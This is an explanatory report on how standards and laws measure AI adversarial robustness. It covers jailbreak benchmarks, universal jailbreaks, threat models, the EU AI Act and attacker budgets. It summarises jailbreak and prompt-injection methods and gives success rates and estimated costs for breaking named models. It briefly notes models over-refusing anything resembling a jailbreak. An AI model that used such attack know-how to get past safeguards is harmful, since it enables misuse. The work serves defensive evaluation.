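# Setting adversarial robustness standards for AI: rare failures, unknown attacks and how much attack data to publish

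## What a robustness standard has to decide

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A robustness standard turns that property into a requirement. The people writing it have to decide matters such as which attacks to run and how many failures to tolerate. It is harder to decide how to allow for failures that are too rare or too new to appear in any test, and how much of the exact attack information from testing to publish.

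### From stop signs to chatbots

Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier that got the originals right gets the altered versions wrong, often with high confidence. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports the same kind of attack on a physical object. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier mistake it for a different sign, chosen in advance, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving vehicle.

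Those figures describe a classifier on its own rather than a whole car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that hide a sign from the camera. The attacks worked at all in only 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, so an attack has to prevent detection every time the car checks for the sign. An attack that succeeds on 85% of checks would succeed on ten in a row only about a fifth of the time, if the checks were independent. But an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, and a low average can hide such failures.

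People who attack chatbots usually want a forbidden answer, and they try to get it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight language models that anyone can download, first plainly and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Results again varied widely around the average. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. That may reflect real robustness, grading error, or a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Because a system that does nothing would score as perfectly safe, Maple and colleagues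 advise reading such scores next to a measure of how capable the system is.

A safeguard is any layer meant to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, or limiting who gets access. Developers increasingly combine several of these, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers still succeed at a high rate, and progress on worst-case robustness has been slow.

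The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. Suppose an attacker tries one request a hundred times and gets the answer once. The rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by requests, and an attacker who needs only one answer cares about the second figure. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Whoever runs the test decides how many count as "most", so the term is hard to interpret unless the threshold is given.

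### The parts of a standard

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. There is a shared vocabulary for attacks, set out by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST. They classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends on how the AI system is used.

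A complete standard has six parts. A compact example is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines this standard and applies it to the leading commercial models.

| Part | What it settles | The FAR.AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the system withstands | No common jailbreak, or easily found variation on one, reliably yields working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks |
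| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they can access, what they know and what they want | An outsider who sends prompts through the developer's programming interface, combines mostly public techniques and does not adapt them to the replies |
| Test | Which attacks, which requests, and who grades the answers | 1,500 combinations of techniques; those that survive two screening rounds face 72 harmful requests in each domain; AI models grade the answers |
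| Pass mark | The result a system must reach | A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, which is 54 of the 72 |
| Period of validity | How long the result holds, and what ends it | Version 1.0, with periodic revisions, and fresh tests as new models come out |
| Record | What the testers keep, and who may see it | A redacted public report; the full version on request for governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers |

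*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, addresses many of the same questions from the developer's side. The developer first states a requirement, including the threat actors and assumptions behind it. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and finally writes a justification for third parties to criticise. The process has no fixed pass mark, so third parties judge whether the developer's evidence is enough.

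The threat model is the easiest of the six parts to overlook when reading a result. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas by late 2025 testers at the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. The two groups tested different models, but they also used different kinds of attack. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the attack based on the target's responses, because running them at scale costs too much. The institute's testers were experts with time to spend, and the time they needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Timm and colleagues say that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model".

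A robustness claim has to name a deployment as well as a model. GovAI points out that a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different types of customer, so a single verdict on the model could be true of one product but not another.

### The long tail

The long tail consists of inputs and attacks that tests mostly miss because each one is rare or hasn't been invented yet. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for categories with few training examples, as in *TAET* (2025), but that is a separate problem.) The long tail contains two kinds of uncertainty that call for different treatment.

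One kind concerns known types of attack that seldom succeed. Timm and colleagues worked from 67 building blocks, which combine into more than a hundred million distinct attacks. That is too many to run, but a tester can run a random sample and estimate how common the successful ones are. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that roughly 6% and 2% of attacks drawn in the same way would work. Even if no attack in the sample succeeds, the tester can calculate a statistical upper limit on the success rate.

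The other kind concerns types of attack nobody has thought of. There is no population of these to sample, so testing a million more combinations of the 67 known parts would reveal nothing about a sixty-eighth. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new technique may defeat them. A standard-setter can prepare for that risk, for example with a short period of validity or a duty to retest, but cannot measure it beforehand.

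A system can meet a rare input by accident or because an adversary searched for it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the accidents with a driving system that might see a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. If a system fails on one in a million of the inputs that come up in ordinary use, it fails about once in a million uses. But an adversary who searches for that input and finds it can use it every time.

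A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on a classifier of handwritten digits shows how much it matters to search for harmful changes instead of adding random noise. After ordinary training, the classifier misread 89.4% of the images they had altered to deceive it. Versions trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on deliberately altered images reduced the rate to 17.9%. The reason is simplest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has *n* pixels, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. Changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by ε*mn*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero, and if the weights are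 of equal size their typical effect is about ε*m*√*n*. For a digit image of 784 pixels, the deliberate change then has 28 times the effect of a typical random one.

Similarly, when an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) chose 500 combinations of FAR.AI's building blocks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for the chatbot Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of randomly drawn combinations. A standard that reports only the random figure measures robustness against an attacker with no skill.

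Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless tentatively suggested that researchers might study accidents and attacks together, because a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can arrange may also cope better with the worst that happens by chance. They also urged work on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand, when much of the field had concentrated on imperceptibly small changes to images. They hoped that work on attacks would help with accidents, and the digit experiment is a warning against assuming the reverse. It involved one small classifier, and the 17.9% came from the same type of attack the model had trained on, but it is still reason enough for a standard to treat good performance on unusual natural inputs as poor evidence of resistance to attack.

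### Why testing and publication are one problem

Attack fidelity is how exactly a reader can reproduce an attack from published information. It ranges from a bare notice that the attack exists to a working tool. Two reports on the same weakness can differ in fidelity if one gives only the class of technique and its effect while the other includes the prompt. Maple and colleagues propose that anyone about to publish ask whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

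An outsider needs fairly detailed attack data to check a test result. A report that a model resisted 98% of attacks is worth little if the attacks were weak, and only someone who has seen them can tell. But publishing the attacks changes what the test measures, because developers patch exact prompts that circulate widely. For this reason, Timm and colleagues expected verbatim public jailbreaks to work less well and built fresh versions of the same mechanisms. Since patching a prompt leaves its mechanism intact, a model could score perfectly on a published set and still be vulnerable to variations on it.

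A tester can learn about the hundred million other attacks from a random sample only if the developer has not treated the sampled ones specially. Once the developer has seen and patched those 1,000, running them again yields a better score but no information about the rest. Automated graders have the same weakness, since a developer who can see the grader can tune answers to score well. Attackers can also read the published material.

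If a test's contents are secret, outsiders can't notice that it left out a whole type of attack. As a compromise, Maple and colleagues published their classification of attacks, scoring rubric and overall results, withheld the prompts, templates and code, and reserved the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. Readers can see from the published material that the test didn't cover conversations of more than one turn or systems that use tools, but they cannot check the quality of the attacks within each category.

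### Who wants to know what

Developers want to know which safeguard failed and how, preferably before the public does. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report ahead of publication for that reason. Outside evaluators want enough access to attack the real product, and some assurance that the developer has not trained on the test. Their number is growing. On 1 December 2026 the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) launched a safety index that includes its own check of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A standards body cares more about whether two laboratories that run the same test on the same system get the same answer.

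A regulator needs more than a success rate to make a decision about a particular deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses that gap with an example safety case, a structured argument from test evidence to a conclusion about safety. Regulators may also need the means to check for themselves. In July 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought together specialists from industry, universities and government. Most of them wanted policymakers to provide test beds or enable audits as well as write standards.

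Attackers want to know which system is weakest and what works on it, and a published ranking can reveal the weakest system without giving any attack details. Timm and colleagues estimate that someone with their tools could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that terrorists refused by one model could try others. They still published the ranking and the cost estimates, hoping that developers would compete to rank higher.

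## What existing standards and laws require

No major law or published standard in force in December 2026 sets a minimum level of adversarial robustness for AI systems. The European Union legally requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but doesn't specify which attacks to run or how many failures are acceptable. American guidance and international standards provide vocabulary and methods that companies can choose whether to use. The main industry benchmark scores systems without setting a passing score.

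### The EU AI Act

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that go into medical devices, decide university admissions or assess creditworthiness. They must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

Confusingly, the EU AI Act puts the duty to withstand attacks under cybersecurity rather than robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's terms to those of machine learning and finds that "robustness" in Article 15 covers only unintentional problems, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine producing images in a different format. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components,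 inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues would put jailbreaks there too, although the article concerns "unauthorised third parties", a term that does not easily fit a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have asked for less against attacks because a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) has more control over its own errors than over attackers. The Act accepts that some risk will remain, and it ties the required level of protection to the state of the art, so the level should rise as defences improve.

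General-purpose models such as large language models have separate rules. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, using their own staff or outsiders, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A recital, which explains the article but is not binding, lists circumvention of safety measures among the cybersecurity threats. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to make these models robust to accidental problems such as noisy data.

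Nobody has to meet Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. This was partly so that companies would have technical standards to work from first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The testing duty for general-purpose models already applies. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, gained its enforcement powers over those models on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

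Providers can show that they meet the duties for general-purpose AI by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission has endorsed. Signatories promise safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment and in the safeguards. They generally send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code gives more detail on who is responsible for a risk than on how to measure it, and has no comparable detail on how often a jailbreak may succeed. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance.

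US state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law specifies which attacks developers must test against or what score a model must reach. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, making it the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

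### Why engineers cannot build to the Act's wording

Article 15 is hard to turn into a test plan because it leaves important terms undefined. The article governs whole systems, while most machine-learning research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring each component to be assessed separately and the results combined, but components depend on one another and the Act gives no method for combining the results. The Act also doesn't define "consistently". One could measure how much a system's robustness varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and the Act doesn't specify how much is acceptable. "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning, so it could refer to coding errors or to anything an attacker can exploit.

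The required level is unclear. The English text requires an "adequate" level for general-purpose models and an "appropriate" one for high-risk systems, which could mean that the level for general-purpose models is lower. Nolte and colleagues point out that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both, which suggests that lawmakers meant the same level for both.

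Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered inputs. The Act lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, and that choice can hide a serious failure. Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients, ten of whom are ill, and classifies every one correctly. Under attack, it misses all ten ill patients but still classifies the rest correctly. The share of correct answers falls only from 100% to 99%, while the share of ill patients detected falls from 100% to zero. A provider could truthfully report only the first figure. Nolte and colleagues call for research on such "robustness hacking".

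Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because EU product law usually states an essential requirement and leaves the detail to technical standards. The European standards bodies draft these standards, and the European Commission checks each one against the law. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. The standard is then "harmonised", and authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must demonstrate compliance another way.

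There is a good case for leaving the details to technical standards. Attackers adapt to each defence, so a list of attacks or a percentage written into legislation would soon be out of date and slow to amend. A technical committee can define the metric, test set-up and required level, and revise them more easily. Nolte and colleagues want standards to do this, though they concede that standards also struggle to keep up with the technology.

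Leaving the detail to committees also means that unelected people may in effect decide how many failures the public has to accept. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The European standards so far

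The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, announced a temporary rule to speed up the process (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Normally a draft goes out for comment, in a stage called the enquiry, and then to a formal vote. Under the temporary rule, a draft with a positive enquiry skips the vote, and any comments are left for the next version. The first published version may therefore omit a type of attack even if a reviewer pointed out that it was missing.

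EN 18286, on quality management, became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a provider organises its work, not how well a system must resist attack. A draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers resistance to attack and supports Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. The enquiry on that draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards catalogue.

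The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has much more structure than the Act. For each type of attack in Article 15(5), it has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack. Its chapter on testing covers the points in a system's life that trigger a test, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. But the overall aim is still "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", and "appropriate" is the Act's own word. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. An assessor would then judge the provider's reasons as well as its test results, much as in the AI Security Institute's approach.

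The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. That fits an image with a few altered pixels, but a jailbreak may be a long, visible piece of text. The draft covers such inputs under "direct prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a system crafted instructions to make it act against its intended use. A laboratory that tested only for adversarial examples as defined could miss most attacks on chatbots.

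It is less clear which standard will cover accidental failures. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives prEN 18229-2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" and dates the draft January 2027, but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization*, from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, listed the same number as a transparency standard and included no robustness standard among the major European drafts. Work on a separate part on accuracy began in August, according to DIN, so the committee may still be dividing up the subject.

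### Voluntary guidance, methods and benchmarks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) has no legal force. It is most useful to a standard-setter for its account of what defences cannot do. In it, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a developer who puts a detector in front of a vulnerable classifier still has to solve the same hard problem.

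Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar result for language models. If a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. But an attacker may need a very long time to find such a prompt, so they still recommend testing before deployment, because closing off many routes of attack can make the effort required more than attackers are able or willing to put in.

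They add that organisations may need protection that does not depend on passing a test. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. No current defence stops every such attack, so designers can assume that some will succeed and limit the damage, for instance by dividing the work between models with different permissions.

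NIST's guidance also covers how to test a defence. Researchers should try to break their own defence using attacks it was not built for. This is slow and difficult, so evaluations of new defences are often less rigorous than they should be. Testers should measure accuracy and robustness together, since improving one can worsen the other. A result for one version of a model may not hold for a compressed version that runs on a phone, because compression keeps the original weaknesses and adds new ones.

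The ISO/IEC 24029 series specifically covers the robustness of neural networks. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 published and draft standards for an EU project on safety-critical AI, and chose only the first two parts of this series for close study. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2 covers the formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the possible alterations to an image, a proof about a classifier of handwritten digits can cover every alteration that changes no pixel by more than ε, including those no attacker has thought of.

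Within those limits, a proof covers every rare failure. But it doesn't cover a rotated digit or a sticker unless someone has described those changes mathematically and included them. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent of ε, because they can change every word of a request and keep its meaning. Formal methods are also expensive. Vassilev and colleagues report that developers in fields such as avionics mostly use them where regulations require it, and that researchers still have to make them work on today's large models.

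ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published a security baseline for AI, EN 304 223. Rescana's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes it as a framework for developers, vendors and operators that covers the whole life of a system and addresses threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection. The standard calls for threat modelling, security testing before release and after major updates, and a published policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Because these requirements apply to what an organisation does, a company could meet all of them and still release a model that an expert can jailbreak in an afternoon.

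MLCommons measures how well a system withstands attack with its Resilience Gap, which is the system's safety score on ordinary harmful requests minus its score on the same kind of requests under attack. In version 0.5, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers first measure a baseline with an existing safety benchmark, then apply a standard set of jailbreaks, including role-play, misdirection and encoding. They use the same automated evaluator for both scores so that a change of grader cannot affect the difference.

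In version 0.5 of the test, the average safety score fell under attack by 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and by 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. For the eight models in version 1.0, subtracting the average score under attack from the average score without attack gives a drop of about 7.6 points. The smaller drop is not evidence of progress, because both the models and the test had changed.

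The gap also doesn't show how often a model gives unsafe answers without an attack. A model that gives unsafe answers to 40% of plain requests and 42% of disguised ones has a gap of 2 points. A model whose rate rises from 1% to 10% has a gap of 9 points, yet it is far safer under attack. Averaging over attacks is also a problem, because MLCommons found that the effect of each tactic varied widely between systems, and an attacker will use whichever works best on the target. A standard that uses the gap should therefore also require testers to report the score under attack and the result for the most successful tactic. MLCommons leaves the organisation running the test to set its own pass mark. The organisation can keep the records as evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

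### Five questions for each instrument

The table compares the standards and laws on who the attacker is and what resources they have, what numerical threshold a system must meet, how to allow for failures that testing missed, when to retest, and what to publish.

| Instrument | Attacker and budget | Required number | Failures not seen in testing | Retesting | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
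| NIST AI 100-2 (voluntary) | Classes of attacker; no budget | None | Test against unforeseen attacks; add measures beyond testing | Monitor compressed models continuously; no schedule | No requirement |
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | "Unauthorised third parties"; no budget | None; "appropriate" level | Accepts some remaining risk | Performance must stay consistent; no schedule | Tested level goes in the instructions for users, with no public report |
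| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Neither | None; "adequate" level | No specific rule | No schedule | Providers document tests but need not publish them |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Realistic misusers, chosen by the provider; no budget figure | Provider sets its own criteria | Safety margin | Updated report, generally every six months for the most capable models | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, minus sensitive details |
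| prEN 18282 (draft) | Clause on the attacker's knowledge | Clause on acceptance criteria; "appropriate" level overall | No guarantee against all attacks | Clause on life-cycle triggers | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (voluntary) | Describes changes to inputs instead of an attacker | User decides | Proof covers every input within set limits | Guidance by life-cycle stage | No requirement |
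| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Developer's own threat model; no budget | None | Monitoring in use | After major updates | Policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
| MLCommons benchmark (voluntary) | User with known techniques; no budget | Resilience Gap, without a pass mark | None | Repeat tests encouraged | Attack categories, scoring and overall results; prompts withheld |

ETSI's rule sensibly requires retesting after a major update to a system, but its weakness is that a new jailbreak technique can defeat a system that has not changed. The Code of Practice allows for this, since signatories must also update their report when they have reason to believe that their earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Someone still has to notice the new technique and recognise that it affects the old result.

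A more basic problem is that these requirements set no attack budget, meaning a limit on how hard the attacker tries. If some prompt will always defeat a model, a requirement to "resist attacks" can't be tested without that limit. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard at least describes its attacker, but it comes from a research organisation and nobody is required to follow it.

Standards committees know how to write such limits. BSI, the British standards body, lists a project on evaluating image-recognition systems. It sorts attacks into four levels of potential. The level depends on the attacker's access to the model, the computing time and number of queries the attack needs, and how visible the manipulation is. For a low-risk product, such as image recognition for personal use with no security role, the testing laboratory would concentrate on attacks that require little or no knowledge of the system.

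## Choosing the attacker and the attacks to test with

A laboratory can only test a system against particular kinds of attacker, so whoever writes the standard has to decide what the attacker can see, how skilled they are, how much they will spend, what counts as a success, and whether they can learn from failed attempts. The same model can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### What image researchers learned from a fixed attacker

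Researchers who attacked image classifiers made the problem manageable by limiting how much the attacker could change a picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on that idea. One of its main rankings uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and can change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a small change leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

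The score is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, and an attack gives only an upper limit. If the classifier gets 30 of 100 images wrong under attack, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 70%, and a better attack might show that it is lower. Croce and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still gets right. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. For almost every classifier, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the developers had published. The top-ranked classifier identified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.56% under attack.

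Some defences make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, for example by adding randomness that disrupts the attack's calculations. Croce and colleagues excluded these from the leaderboard, because exposing them takes an attack designed for each one. AutoAttack also raises a warning when its own result looks unreliable. The leaderboard lists the standard score alongside the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. A chatbot standard could do the same, so that a published result would fall when somebody found a better attack.

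This approach is limited because it tests only one family of attacks. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". The stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign changed some pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a good score on the leaderboard would be little evidence that a model could resist them.

A language model's robustness to one family of attacks can carry over badly to another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on harmful requests in ordinary language. When another AI model kept rewording the requests, the extra training reduced the share that succeeded from 98% to 75%. But when the attacker used the model's internal calculations to find a disruptive string of characters, the share rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues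 think the share rose because such strings look nothing like the training material. A standard that tested only reworded requests would have recorded an improvement, even though the model had become easier to break with these strings.

### Access and skill

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With full access, an attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can calculate how any change to a prompt affects the output. With partial access, the attacker sees the output and the probabilities behind it. With the least access, the attacker sees only the final answer.

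Full access is clearly the right assumption for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that an attacker can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer can't patch copies already in circulation. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models off its first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

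There is still an argument for giving testers full access to a hosted system. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret leaks. The argument for restricted access is that it tests the product people actually attack, including protections that a tester with only the model's weights could not examine. In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, and Anthropic's systems blocked every one before the model started to answer. Anthropic also says that when its filters detect cybersecurity use, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

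Testers should also use the version that customers will get, since later training can undo earlier robustness gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried ready-made jailbreak templates on successive stages of the open model Tulu 3. Within ten attempts, the jailbreaks succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of fine-tuning and on 90% in the final version.

An attacker with restricted access to the target can still prepare attacks on other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack strings on a tiny open model and used them on a model sixteen times larger, whose weights they treated as secret. The strings worked on 15% of requests. Gleave says this kind of transfer has become less effective as companies' training methods have diverged, but a standard for hosted systems should still let testers prepare attacks this way.

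An attacker's skill is harder to standardise than their access. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms that needed little compute were far better than any person at finding attacks on image classifiers, but that experts routinely beat the algorithms on language models. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. A chatbot standard that relies only on software will therefore miss attacks that people would find. But two laboratories with different experts may get different results, so a standard that uses people needs to specify their experience and hours, and preferably require more than one team.

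### How much the attacker will spend

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer real security. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue instead that real attackers have limited resources and choose the attacks with the best return, so a defence can protect a system by making attacks require more resources, as well as by making them rare. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" from traditional computer security, where engineers measure a system by the effort needed to break it.

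A researcher judging a new defence can reasonably assume an attacker with unlimited resources, but a standard needs to limit the attacker's budget, because a test that every product fails doesn't help buyers choose between them. The size of the budget should depend on the harm a successful attack could cause. Having to spend $10,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a government.

The simplest budget is a number of queries, but this ignores computing power, and one attack may need thousands of times more of it than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted arithmetic operations, including those of any model that helps the attacker and of the model that grades the answers. Let *R*(*n*) be the share of harmful requests on which an attack has worked within *n* attempts, and *C*(*n*) the average computation used by then. Their main measure is *C*(*n*) at the smallest *n* for which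 *R*(*n*) reaches 50%.

In tests on three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the largest cost 20 times as much to break as the smallest with an attack that uses a model's internal calculations. With ready-made templates, it cost only 2.8 times as much, and ten attempts still succeeded on 94% of requests. A real attacker would use the templates, so a standard that measured only the expensive attack would make the larger model look much safer than it is. Standards should report the cost of the cheapest attack that works.

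The attacker's budget could also be set in hours of expert work. In the UK AI Security Institute's fortyfold comparison, testers broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new technique to break the later one. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of the team, reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. It also reports that recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

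Counting hours includes the time people spend coming up with ideas, which computing costs leave out. But Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The fortyfold figure comes from one team's work on two models. If its testers became faster as they learned during those six months, the safeguards improved more than fortyfold.

Testers can't estimate a model's robustness from its general ability, so measuring it still takes a lot of expert time. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

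### What counts as one failure

A standard can count failures by attempt, request, campaign or deployment. Counting by attempt helps engineers tell whether a change to a filter made it fail less often. It is also appropriate when an attacker gets only one try, perhaps because the company bans accounts quickly. Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers make new accounts cheap.

Counting requests suits harms that need only one answer. Some harmful projects need dozens, so for those it makes sense to count campaigns, meaning everything one attacker does within the budget. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps working over many exchanges. Finding one is close to a successful campaign, so both FAR.AI and the UK institute look for them. However, a model would pass a test for universal jailbreaks if its only jailbreak unlocked a single very dangerous answer.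 Gleave also discussed why people may be underrating such targeted jailbreaks.

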